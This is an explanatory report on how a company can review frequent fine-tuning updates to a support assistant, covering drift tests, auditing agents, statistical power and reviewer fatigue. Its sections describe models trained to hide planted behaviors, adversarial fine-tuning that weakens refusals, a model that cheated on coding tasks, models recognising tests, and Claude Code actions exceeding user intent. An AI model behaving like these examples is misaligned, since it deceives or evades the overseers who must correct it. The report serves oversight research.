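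Checking a longer list of traits can catch more problems, but it also causes more false alarms. If the company checked each update for 100 traits, and each check had an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm, about 63 percent of harmless updates would be flagged at least once ($1 - 0.99^{100}$). The company could raise the thresholds to reduce false alarms, but it would then miss weaker effects.

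A model judge doesn't need a list of possible behaviors to choose from. When Ye and colleagues let a judge make four guesses in its own words, none matched the intended behavior for 19 percent of datasets, about the same share that all three judges missed when given the list of eight. The two tests used different models and scoring, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that a company loses little by asking a judge an open question. The judge might also name a behavior the company would not have thought to list.

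## Testing the updated model instead of reading its data

A company can also find out what an update does by applying it to a trial copy and testing the copy with questions. The reviewer doesn't have to guess whether 2,000 answers about password resets will change what the assistant refuses, because the company can count refusals before and after the update. This is quick for small models, since SEAL trains and tests each copy in 30 to 45 seconds.

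*Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (2026) describes a loop of this kind for a model that advises on software security. Most stages run automatically in an isolated environment, but a person must approve each model before it reaches users. Each cycle starts with the change that takes the fewest resources and is easiest to undo, such as a new prompt, and changes the weights only if measurements show that this isn't enough. The loop tests every candidate on the same items. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that when a model proposes its own improvements, the effects of a bad one carry over into later training, which is a reason to test before the next update begins.

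The company should release the exact copy it tested, because a second training run on the same data can produce a slightly different model. It also needs to know which weights produced each answer. In the security project, an automatic file migration replaced the weights behind two of the systems being compared mid-run. The project's rule is to record the model's identity with every response and to exclude any run where that record changes or is missing.

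### Four kinds of test

For the support assistant, the tests might look like this.

| Test | What the company would run | A result that should hold up the update |
|---|---|---|
| Intended gain | Questions about the new returns policy, worded differently from the training examples | The copy still quotes the 60-day limit |
| Retained skills | Past requests about deliveries, passwords and everything else | Wrong answers that yesterday's version got right |
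| Refusal rate | Harmful requests, plus harmless ones that sound alarming | The copy answers more harmful requests or turns away more ordinary customers |
| Open-ended probing | Free conversation on subjects unrelated to the update | A new habit or opinion that nobody asked for |

To check that a model has kept its skills, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a frozen set of test cases that represent the model's main tasks and past failures. The company reruns the set whenever the model, the prompts or the underlying documents change. The wording of an answer may vary, but new factual errors, weaker refusals and leaks of sensitive information count as failures.

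An average score can hide such failures behind gains elsewhere. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) therefore uses a stricter rule for agents that revise their own operating rules. The whole set fails if any earlier case gets worse by more than a fixed amount on any measure, however much the others improve. A company using this rule with a language model would need to repeat the failed cases before rejecting anything. If each of 1,000 cases had a 1 percent chance of a random bad answer, about ten would fail every day even if the model had not changed.

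The reviewer then reads the answers that changed. If the drift score from *RADE* shows that the outcome changed for 20 of 1,000 requests, the old and new answers total about 6,000 words, at 150 words per answer, compared with 300,000 words in the batch.

### Reasoning can hide a change

The settings a model runs under can determine whether a test finds anything. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (October 2026), Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions and answers, varying the share of answers that gave subtly harmful advice. This model can reason in writing before it answers, and an operator can switch that off. Kaplan then asked it questions that offered extra resources, access or independence, and counted how often it declined the offer. The table shows how far that rate fell below that of a copy trained only on correct advice,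 and how often the model gave harmful answers to new medical questions.

| Harmful share of training data (%) | Fall in declining, reasoning on (points) | Fall in declining, reasoning off (points) | Harmful medical answers, reasoning on (%) | Harmful medical answers, reasoning off (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.0 | 4.7 | 0 | 8 |
| 50 | 0.9 | 15.0 | 0 | 25 |
| 75 | 1.2 | 30.4 | 2 | 42 |
| 100 | 12.1 | 42.9 | 7 | 54 |

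A company that tested only with reasoning on would have approved the model whose training data was 75 percent harmful. If it later switched reasoning off to save money, customers would have seen the behavior its tests had missed. Even when reasoning was limited to 256 tokens, which usually cut the model off before it finished, the tests missed about four-fifths of the change in that model.

The model doesn't seem to have been hiding bad intentions. Kaplan scored the reasoning as well as the answers, and misaligned reasoning followed by an acceptable answer made up less than 2 percent of replies. One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly. The same explanation would apply to a support assistant that trains on plain question-and-answer pairs.

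These results come from one small reasoning model and deliberately harmful data. Still, the company can easily run every test both with and without reasoning. Even if it never plans to turn reasoning off, the results without reasoning show more of what the training did.

### How many prompts a test needs

Models answer differently each time, so two tests of an unchanged model rarely give identical scores. A test needs enough prompts to distinguish a real fall from this noise. If the old version refuses a share $p_1$ of harmful requests and the new one a share $p_2$, the number of prompts for each version is approximately

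$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent, which means that an unchanged model will appear to have changed in one test out of 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 percent, so the test will detect a real fall of this size four times out of five. For a fall from 98 to 96 percent, the calculation is

$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{0.0196 + 0.0384}{0.02^2} \approx 1{,}140.$$

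For a fall from 98 to 97.5 percent, $n$ is about 13,800, which is twelve times as many prompts for a difference a quarter as large. Running them is easy, but collecting 13,800 distinct harmful requests is hard. With 520 prompts, the number He and colleagues used, a test can reliably detect a fall from 98 percent only if it is about 3.2 points or more. Kaplan calculated that the smallest fall a set of 35 harmful requests could detect was 11 to 23 points, depending on the model and its settings.

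Rewording the same questions doesn't solve the problem. Kaplan asked each of his other questions in six ways and found that similarity among the answers made the variance of a comparison up to three times as large. A test with 200 questions in six versions each could therefore be only as precise as one with 400 independent prompts.

Giving both versions the same prompts helps more. Let $b$ be the share of prompts that the old version refuses and the new one answers, and $c$ the share that change the other way. The fall in the refusal rate is $b - c$, and the number of prompts is approximately

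$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{(b-c)^2}.$$

If $b$ is 2.2 percent and $c$ is 0.2 percent, about 460 prompts are enough to detect the two-point fall. If random variation raises the shares to 3 and 1 percent, about 780 are needed. Running each prompt several times reduces that variation. In an example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), collecting ten answers per question from each model instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

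A reviewer learns very little from a report of "no significant change" in a small test. The report would be more useful if it stated the largest loss that the test can rule out, as Kaplan does. If both versions refuse 98 percent of 1,140 separate prompts, the company can rule out a loss of more than about one percentage point with 95 percent confidence. Requiring this figure before approval also removes the incentive to run a small test, because a small test can rule out only large losses.

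### Fifty small losses

Suppose the company accepts any update that costs at most one point of the refusal rate. An update that costs half a point satisfies the rule, and so does another one the next day. After 50 such updates, the refusal rate is

$$98 - 50 \times 0.5 = 73 \text{ percent}.$$

Every update passed, and more accurate measurement wouldn't have changed that, because the rule allows each step. A significance test against the previous day's version would do little better. With 1,140 prompts per version, it would flag about three of the 50 updates for a fall in refusals, and it would flag about one even if none of them did any harm.

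The company therefore also needs to compare each trial copy with a fixed reference, such as the last version that went through a full safety review. After four updates, the total loss is two points, which the same test detects 80 percent of the time. After eight updates, it is four points, which the test will almost certainly detect.

The company still needs to compare each version with the previous one. Suppose an early update raised the refusal rate from 98 to 99.5 percent and today's lowers it to 98 again. A comparison with the fixed reference shows no change, even though today's update made the model worse. The reference must also stay fixed, because if the company replaces it with each approved version, it is again comparing each version only with its predecessor.

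Kaplan wanted to isolate the effect of the harmful answers, so he used a copy fine-tuned on correct medical advice as his reference. The support company has a different purpose and should use the original model, because correct advice can also weaken refusals. Fine-tuning on correct advice lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 percentage points in a Llama model and by 31 points in the Qwen model with reasoning off. Those figures rest on only 35 requests, and Kaplan treats them as exploratory, but they agree with the earlier experiments on harmless data.

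Updates stored as separate adapters need to be tested together. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that merging adapters may erase the safety assumptions under which people evaluated each one. If the assistant runs with 50 adapters, the trial copy has to include all of them.

### Looking for changes nobody listed

The company also needs a method that can find changes nobody thought to test for, because tests of refusals and refunds can't reveal that the assistant has started to write in a Victorian style. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) presents a method in which software compares two models' free text and describes how they differ.

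The software groups prompts by subject and has both models answer them. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and describes how the two models' answers differ. Another language model uses that description to score new answers without being told which model wrote them. The software keeps only the descriptions that help tell the models apart in a statistical test, and it applies a correction designed to keep false findings to about 5 percent of those reported.

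Pope and colleagues gave a model a secret instruction to adopt one of 36 characters and ran the comparison four times for each. In every run, at least one description identified the character. Instructions like these cause large changes, so finding them is a fairly easy test. A harder test used a Llama model in which the researchers had edited ten facts. Yes-or-no tests of its personality showed almost no change, but the comparison showed that it kept bringing up Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and more often endorsed dominance and justified harm. Some of the edited facts concerned that part of the world.

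The method's results depend on the prompts. Pope and colleagues also examined a model trained to forget Harry Potter. None of 135 descriptions based on personality prompts passed the statistical test, but about ten of 50 did when the prompts asked the models to complete statements about people and other named subjects. The model had become vaguer and less accurate on those statements. At about nine cents per description, comparing 200 groups of prompts would cost the support company around $18 a day.

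Other methods compare the models' internal activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) fed ordinary web text, unrelated to the training, to models before and after fine-tuning. They averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens, identified words related to it, and amplified it while the model generated answers. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments".

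An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 received these results and had to work out the purpose of the training. It identified the broad aim for 91 percent of 33 models after at most five questions to each pair of models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39 percent, with up to 50 questions. The first agent also worked out, without asking any questions, that a model trained on number lists had learned a preference for cats, which reading the lists would not have revealed.

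However, these traces seem to come from narrow training. Broad chat-style training left little or no trace, and when Minder and colleagues mixed an equal amount of unrelated text into the narrow training data, no agent reliably identified even its general subject. A support assistant's daily batch is probably somewhere between narrow and broad. Including old examples to prevent forgetting would make the batch more varied and probably make the update harder to detect this way.

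Harmless training also changes a model's internal activations. Kaplan measured activations for several traits and found that the power-seeking reading rose with the harmful share of the training data, even at shares where the model's answers looked normal with reasoning on. But training on correct advice alone shifted the reading about twice as much as the further shift from adding harmful content, and it didn't make the model's behavior worse. A company using this reading as an alarm would need to know how much an ordinary update shifts it.

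*Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) reports up to 95 percent accuracy in detecting side effects by comparing models internally, without access to the training data. That figure is the best result across three kinds of modification. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) recommends its scan only as a quick first check. The company blocks a model that fails or sends it to a reviewer, and it still tests the behavior of a model that passes.

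### Automated auditors

An auditing agent is a language model that investigates another model, choosing each question based on what it has found so far. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) asked an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 to rate how dangerous a fine-tuned model was, from 0 to 10. They used eight harmful fine-tuning runs, in which each training example looked harmless by itself, and five benign ones. The agent audited each run 20 times with each set of tools. For the harmful runs, the table gives the percentage of audits in which the agent flagged the run.

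| What the agent could use | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the models before and after training | 1.4 | 6.9 |
| A standard test of 330 harmful requests | 19.4 | 29.4 |
| The training data | 23.1 | 43.1 |
| All three | 35.6 | 58.8 |
| A fuller set, including summaries of the data, tests adapted to it and the ability to run code | 56.2 | 60.1 |

The 1 percent column is fragile because each setup had 100 audits of benign runs, so 1 percent is a single audit. When the ability to run code was removed from the fullest set, the detection rate was 4.2 percent at 1 percent false alarms and 59.5 percent at 5 percent, which suggests that a few high scores for benign runs caused most of the difference.

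Some of the false alarms were partly justified. A model fine-tuned on text in Kashmiri had stopped refusing some harmful requests, although its answers weren't very useful. The researchers counted this run as benign because nobody intended harm, but that kind of alarm is valuable to a company worried about accidental side effects.

If one update in 200 is harmful, about 22 percent of the updates the agent flags with its fullest set of tools would be harmful, compared with 7 percent for the hypothetical model judge in the previous section. The reviewer would investigate about four harmless updates for each harmful one, which seems manageable. However, the agent would miss nearly half of the harmful updates, and attackers' datasets may be easier or harder to detect than accidentally harmful ones.

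In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could identify a model's hidden behavior without access to its training data. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattering every user or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to admit it. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behavior. With ordinary chat, one of the guesses was right in 35.5 percent of runs. The best additional tool, which generated many openings for the model to continue as raw text, raised this to 58.0 percent. On the hardest group of models, the average was 22.2 percent.

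Ten guesses make success easier. Every model had something to find, so these figures don't measure false alarms. The models had also learned to hide the behavior, which a support assistant probably wouldn't do. More capable agents should do better than either of these, but an extra tool isn't certain to help. The agent never used the basic version of the raw-text tool in two-thirds of the runs where Sheshadri and colleagues offered it. A tool intended to make the models more honest led them to confess to faults they didn't have, and the success rate fell to 22.3 percent.

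### What the tests miss

A test set covers only the situations someone put into it. The strict rule in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* detects only losses that show up in its test cases, and the paper's metrics cover task performance, so a loss of honesty could go unnoticed.

Tests can miss rare behavior even when they cover the right subject. If 3,000 varied requests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, an assistant that handles 10,000 conversations a day would fail in about ten of them.

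Some behavior also depends on a condition that random requests seldom meet. One model Sheshadri and colleagues built gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The chat-only agent rarely discovered this. When another tool had the model write messages from imaginary users, many of them claimed to work for Anthropic, and the agent identified the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model.

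The format of the test matters too. Kaplan describes a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and become misaligned. Further safety training on chat questions made it look safe in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when acting as an agent. If the support assistant can issue refunds, the company should ask it what it would do and also test it on a working copy of the refund system with fake accounts.

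A model may also recognize that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that every model it studied distinguishes internally between tests and real use. This ability appears to grow with model size. The paper also describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

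Recognizing a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. Two language models rated Kaplan's questions about 6 out of 7 for how much they resembled a test. Across the 30 questions about self-interest, though, answers to the more test-like ones drifted no more or less than answers to the others. Kaplan can't rule out an effect. Copies of real customer requests, with the personal details removed, would probably look less like a test than questions written for the purpose. Releasing the update to a few customers first would also provide evidence from real use.

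If the assistant writes its own tests, they will tend to have the same gaps as its training data, as they would if SEAL wrote its own questions. No experiment seems to have measured how much this matters. If the company also rewards the assistant for passing, the reward favors writing easy questions, whether or not the model intends this.

People or an unrelated model should therefore write the tests, and the assistant shouldn't be able to read them, even indirectly. The assistant learns from its recent conversations, so the company must keep test conversations out of the training logs.

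A system can also pass without improving by making repeated attempts. A test with 80 percent power to detect a two-point fall misses a real fall of that size one time in five. If the system makes a new version after each failure, and every version has the same two-point fall, the chance of passing at least once in three independent tests is $1 - 0.8^3$, about 49 percent. The reviewer should see the failed attempts as well as the successful one.

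### What reading still adds

The training data was the most useful single source in the experiment by Egler and colleagues. The agent detected more harmful runs by reading the data than by running the standard test, and far more than by asking the model questions. This was because it often noticed an unusual pattern in the data and then tested the model with the same pattern, which it would not have known to do otherwise.

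Reading is also the more direct way to find a false statement. Suppose one of the 2,000 examples says a toaster has a three-year warranty when the warranty lasts only one year. A reviewer who checks the example against the product page will find the mistake straight away, while a test will find it only if it includes a question about that toaster. The same applies to private information, such as the values that Irregular planted. A search of the training file could find a customer's address before any training, but a tester would have to ask the model the right question to obtain it.

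Reading the data can also help explain a test result. Suppose the trial copy starts refusing to discuss lithium batteries. A search of the batch might find 30 examples in which the assistant correctly declined to help customers open a battery, and none in which it explained how to charge or recycle one. The company could then add examples of safe questions and test a new copy, instead of discarding all 2,000 examples. If the search found nothing about batteries, the cause might be the training settings, an earlier update or a hidden effect of unrelated examples. The reviewer would still have good reason to reject the update, but couldn't say which example was at fault.

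## What happens to reviewers' attention over many approvals

A reviewer who would spot a bad training example on the first day may approve the same example after months of batches with nothing wrong in them. No one seems to have measured this approval fatigue in people who review model updates. The closest evidence comes from programmers who approve the actions of AI coding agents, and older research covers radiologists and prescribing doctors.

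### Permission prompts in Claude Code

In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asks the user for permission before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 percent of these prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97 percent. Users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39 percent of those Claude proposed.

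About 62 percent of users had also at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. People may turn off an approval step they find tedious.

Anthropic studied how often people stop dangerous commands by paying 1,053 professional testers, recruited by a research vendor, to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the organizers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

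The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6 percent. The rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a language model approves or blocks each action in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent, and its rate didn't fall in longer sessions.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17 to 5 percent compares different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start, which would explain some of the decline without anyone's attention slipping. The overall figure of 13.6 percent doesn't have this problem, but it may understate how careful people are at work, because the testers had less to lose than a developer whose own files are at risk.

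Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. The planted commands were also easier for the classifier to catch than some real ones. In the earlier post, Anthropic reported that the classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. It also said there that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews each action carefully. Simon Willison pointed out on his blog that auto mode would still have let through 11 percent of the planted commands. These are objections to auto mode, though, and the testers' poor result doesn't depend on how well the classifier works.

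The testers stopped planted commands less often when auto mode had also missed them. They stopped six of the 116 that auto mode allowed, or 5 percent, compared with 15 percent of those it blocked. The commands that an automatic check misses are the ones a company hopes a person will catch.

### What a 97 percent approval rate shows

A 97 percent approval rate sounds like rubber-stamping, but a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were fine. Let $b$ be the share of requests that are bad, $c$ the share of bad requests that the reviewer rejects (the catch rate), and $f$ the share of good requests that the reviewer rejects unnecessarily. The approval rate is

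$$A = 1 - bc - (1-b)f.$$

The table gives three imaginary reviewers who all approve 97 percent of requests. The two inattentive ones have the testers' catch rate.

| Reviewer | Bad requests (%) | Catch rate (%) | Good requests rejected (%) | Bad requests approved, per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Inattentive, few bad requests | 0.1 | 13.6 | 3 | 0.9 |
| Inattentive, many bad requests | 20 | 13.6 | 0.3 | 173 |

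Anthropic acknowledges that most permission prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. In the earlier tests, its classifier blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions, so the classifier seems to approve an even larger share than users do, although the two figures cover different sets of actions.

The support company would learn even less from the approval rate. If one daily update in 200 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would reject one or two a year and approve 99.5 percent, while someone who never opened the file would approve 100 percent.

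Hospitals have the same difficulty with drug alerts, the warnings that prescribing software shows when a new drug may interact badly with another or trigger an allergy. Doctors can override these alerts and prescribe the drug anyway. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports that doctors in primary care overrode 60 percent of 24,849 interaction alerts, and that 68.2 percent of the 496 overrides checked were appropriate. If that share held for all the overrides, doctors would have been right to override 41 percent of the alerts and wrong to override 19 percent. But the checked cases came from the 62 providers who overrode most often, so the true split may differ.

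*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which override rates ranged from 46.2 to 96.2 percent and the share of overrides that were appropriate ranged from 29.4 to 100 percent. Telling a careless reviewer from a careful one requires judging individual decisions.

### Crowded and repeated requests

Two common explanations for why people stop responding to alerts are overload and desensitization. In overload, people receive too many alerts at once to sort the useful ones from the rest. In desensitization, the same alert has less effect the longer people have been exposed to it.

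Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested both explanations on three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians. The clinicians accepted fewer than 1 percent of drug alerts, which left little room for the rate to fall. They accepted about a fifth of clinical reminders, such as a prompt to offer a vaccine, so the reminders were more informative. The likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30 percent for each additional reminder per visit, and by 10 percent for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

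The number of patients or visits made no measurable difference. Desensitization would predict that acceptance of six newly introduced reminders would decline over the following months, but it did not. The study was observational, so something else about the clinicians with crowded screens could explain part of the pattern. But if the pattern holds for reviewers of training data, one decision a day for a year may harm attention less than 2,000 similar examples in one sitting.

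### Why people miss rare faults

People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, even if they aren't tired. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe showed this with working radiologists in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013). Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with visible cancers and 50 normal ones to a hospital's ordinary screening work. Cancer was present in about 1 percent of the mammograms the 14 radiologists read in that time, and the radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 added cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12 percent of the cancers. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

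The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the number of cancers. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a more controlled experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which the miss rate rose from 7 to 30 percent when the share of images containing targets fell from half to 1 percent.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity had no reliable effect on people's ability to distinguish targets from other things, but it made them require much more evidence before reporting a target. Smaller studies found larger shifts in the evidence required, possibly because of publication bias, so the true average shift is probably smaller than the pooled one.

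Demanding more evidence makes sense up to a point. Suppose a reviewer notices something slightly odd about an example. To keep the total cost of mistakes low, the reviewer should flag it when

$$\frac{P(\text{oddity}\mid\text{bad example})}{P(\text{oddity}\mid\text{good example})} > \frac{1-b}{b}\cdot\frac{F}{M},$$

where $b$ is the share of bad examples, $F$ is the cost of a false alarm and $M$ is the cost of a miss. If half the examples are bad and both mistakes cost the same, the threshold is 1. If only 1 percent are bad, it rises to 99, and the reviewer should flag only near-certain faults. But if a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 again. For the support company, a false alarm costs a minute with the returns policy and a miss could teach the assistant a wrong refund rule. Its reviewer should flag examples about as readily as if half of them were bad, which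 probably won't feel natural after a week without finding any.

### Deference to the machine's recommendation

If a reviewer receives test results and automatic scores along with the data, the reviewer may simply agree with them, which researchers call automation bias. In an experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, gives the percentage of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

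| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

Even very experienced readers followed advice that contradicted an image in front of them. The figures don't predict error rates in a clinic, because the suggestions didn't come from a real product and nearly a third of the later ones were wrong.

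A false all-clear is the more relevant mistake for the support company, because its screening software will report no problem on most days. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, radiologists' median cancer detection rate fell from 71 to 39 percent when an AI system wrongly suggested no cancer. They also looked at these cases less closely.

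*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to a machine when its output is harder to check, and that its explanations don't reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. A prediction of how 2,000 examples will change a model is very hard to check. If the assistant also explains why its update is safe, the reviewer may become less careful.

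### From commands to training data

A programmer can recognize a clearly dangerous command on sight, and the testers still approved 86 percent of them. The harm in a training batch may be invisible. Let $a$ be the chance that a reviewer really examines a faulty example and $v$ the chance that an attentive reader recognizes the fault. The catch rate is then

$$c = a\,v.$$

For a wrong refund limit, $v$ is close to 1 if the reviewer has the policy at hand, so catching the error depends almost entirely on attention. For the math problems that undid Llama 2's refusals, $v$ is close to zero, and a rested reviewer would do no better than an exhausted one. Measures against fatigue raise only $a$. They can help reviewers catch false statements, private information and strange training settings, but not effects that reviewers can't detect by reading the data.

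It is also hard for reviewers of training data to learn what a harmful batch looks like, because they get weaker feedback than programmers who approve commands. A programmer who approves a bad command may find files missing within seconds. A data reviewer has to wait for tests of the trial copy, often can't connect a bad result to a particular example, and gets no feedback if the tests don't cover the change.

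A lack of feedback doesn't necessarily make reviewers less alert. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every decision made the bias against reporting rare targets larger. When targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. In some experiments where people sorted items into categories without feedback, they instead widened the rare category as its members became scarcer. A data reviewer with no feedback might therefore approve too much or begin to flag harmless wording.

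Permission prompts also interrupt programmers during other work, dozens or hundreds of times a day, whereas the support company's reviewer makes one decision a day about a proposal with a stated purpose, which is more like judging a plan. But that decision depends on 2,000 small judgments about individual examples, which are more like permission prompts. The reviewer could think hard about whether to approve the update after only skimming most of the data.

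### Fewer and larger decisions

Users rejected 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of permission prompts, which suggests that people think harder about a few large decisions than about many small ones. Part of the gap probably arises because a user may reject a safe plan in favor of a different approach, but has little reason to reject a command that lists files. Ancker and colleagues' study of reminders is better evidence for the same conclusion, because it compared similar requests at different densities.

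The company could have its reviewer judge 30 groups of similar examples instead of 2,000 separate ones. Software could show one example from each set of near-duplicates, with a count so the reviewer can still see how much weight the batch gives to a subject. Replacing seven daily updates with a weekly one would mean fewer decisions but no less reading. Each rejection would also lose the company a week of learning instead of a day, which gives the reviewer a reason to approve.

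Changing the question may help more. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which people chose the item in an image that most resembled the target, instead of judging whether the target was there. The rare-target effect disappeared, but it returned in a later study that added a second question about whether the chosen item was a target.

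At an airport, this approach would flag something in every bag. It is more practical for reviewing training data, because removing ten good examples from 2,000 does almost no harm. The company could ask the reviewer for the ten most worrying examples each day, then leave them out or send them to a specialist, without asking whether they are bad. No one appears to have tried this with training data.

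### Planted faults

Airport security already uses planted faults. Many countries require software that inserts fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and notifies screeners as soon as they detect one that it was not real. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take further training.

Planted faults can also improve detection of real ones. Becker and colleagues had students look for a T among Ls on screens that contained a T 10 percent of the time. In one version they mixed in 50 screens that all contained a T and, after each answer, showed the students where it was. The students then found more of the Ts on the ordinary screens. In a later experiment with two possible targets, the detection rate on ordinary screens was 75.6 percent with planted targets and 68.0 percent without. The benefit seems to come mainly from making targets feel more common and less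 from feedback.

The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. When every planted target was the same letter, detection of the other letter didn't improve. If the support company plants only wrong refund limits, its reviewer may get better at finding those but no better at noticing that the assistant has become too eager to please.

Other results are mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways Wolfe and colleagues tried to reduce the rare-target effect. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms, though Becker and colleagues did not find that increase in false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did no better than having two people read every mammogram. Adding a second reviewer is therefore a reasonable alternative to planting cases,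 though it doubles the labor and studies disagree about how much it helps with rare targets.

Unlike a second reviewer, planted faults also let the company measure the catch rate. Suppose the company adds five faulty examples to each day's batch for four days and the reviewer finds 14 of the 20. The estimated catch rate is 70 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 46 to 88 percent. If the reviewer also found seven real faults in that time, there were probably about $7/0.7 = 10$, and about three got through. This estimate assumes that real faults are as easy to see as planted ones. The software also has to remove every planted example before training, or the assistant will learn the planted errors.

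The company could also test for harm that reviewers can't see by reading. It could save a batch that made a trial copy of the model worse, update the dates and product names, and show it to the reviewer again months later. If the reviewer keeps approving such batches, the company knows that more careful reading won't catch that kind of harm and that it needs to rely on tests.

### A prediction before the results

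The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment saw the machine's suggestion before committing to a view. A data reviewer could instead write down a verdict and a prediction before opening the test results and screening scores. The prediction might be that answers about returns will change and refusals will not. If the trial copy then refuses fewer harmful requests, the reviewer will find that result harder to explain away.

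The reviewer would need to know the update's purpose first, but the assistant's argument for approving it could come later. Anthropic made a similar choice for its classifier, which receives the user's messages and Claude's actions but not Claude's explanations, so that they can't sway its decision toward approval. Adding Claude's messages and the results of its actions made the classifier worse at catching actions that went too far.

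None of this shows that the method works for human reviewers, and the studies of radiologists and clinicians described here did not test it. Writing predictions can become a habit too. A reviewer may type "no change expected" two hundred times, though scoring the predictions would expose this.

### Limits on reviewing time

Limiting how long a person reviews without a break seems sensible, but there is little evidence for any particular limit. The figures from Claude Code suggest stopping well before the fiftieth decision, if the decline reflects fatigue and not a difference between testers. Ancker and colleagues found no effect of the total amount of work. The radiologists who missed only 12 percent of cancers in the laboratory read 100 cases in about three hours, so attention can hold up over a long session when there is plenty to find.

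Forcing people to spend longer on each decision has a worse record. According to Becker and colleagues, making people wait before answering did not eliminate the rare-target effect. Showing them which parts of the screen they hadn't looked at didn't make their searches more thorough. Filming them improved detection overall but left the gap between rare and common targets unchanged. Requiring reviewers to keep each batch open for at least an hour would not guarantee that they examined it.

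A daily limit on review time could still improve the record of each approval. If the company allows two hours of review a day, one person clearly can't read all 300,000 words, so the company has to choose which examples that person reads. The approval record can then list those examples and state that no person read the rest.

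## How the work of review grows with the frequency of updates

Some products already update their models several times a day. The best-documented case is Cursor, which can release a new version of its coding model, Composer, as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains how the company does this. Daily Dose of Data Science dates the announcement to March 2026.

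### Cursor's five-hour cycle

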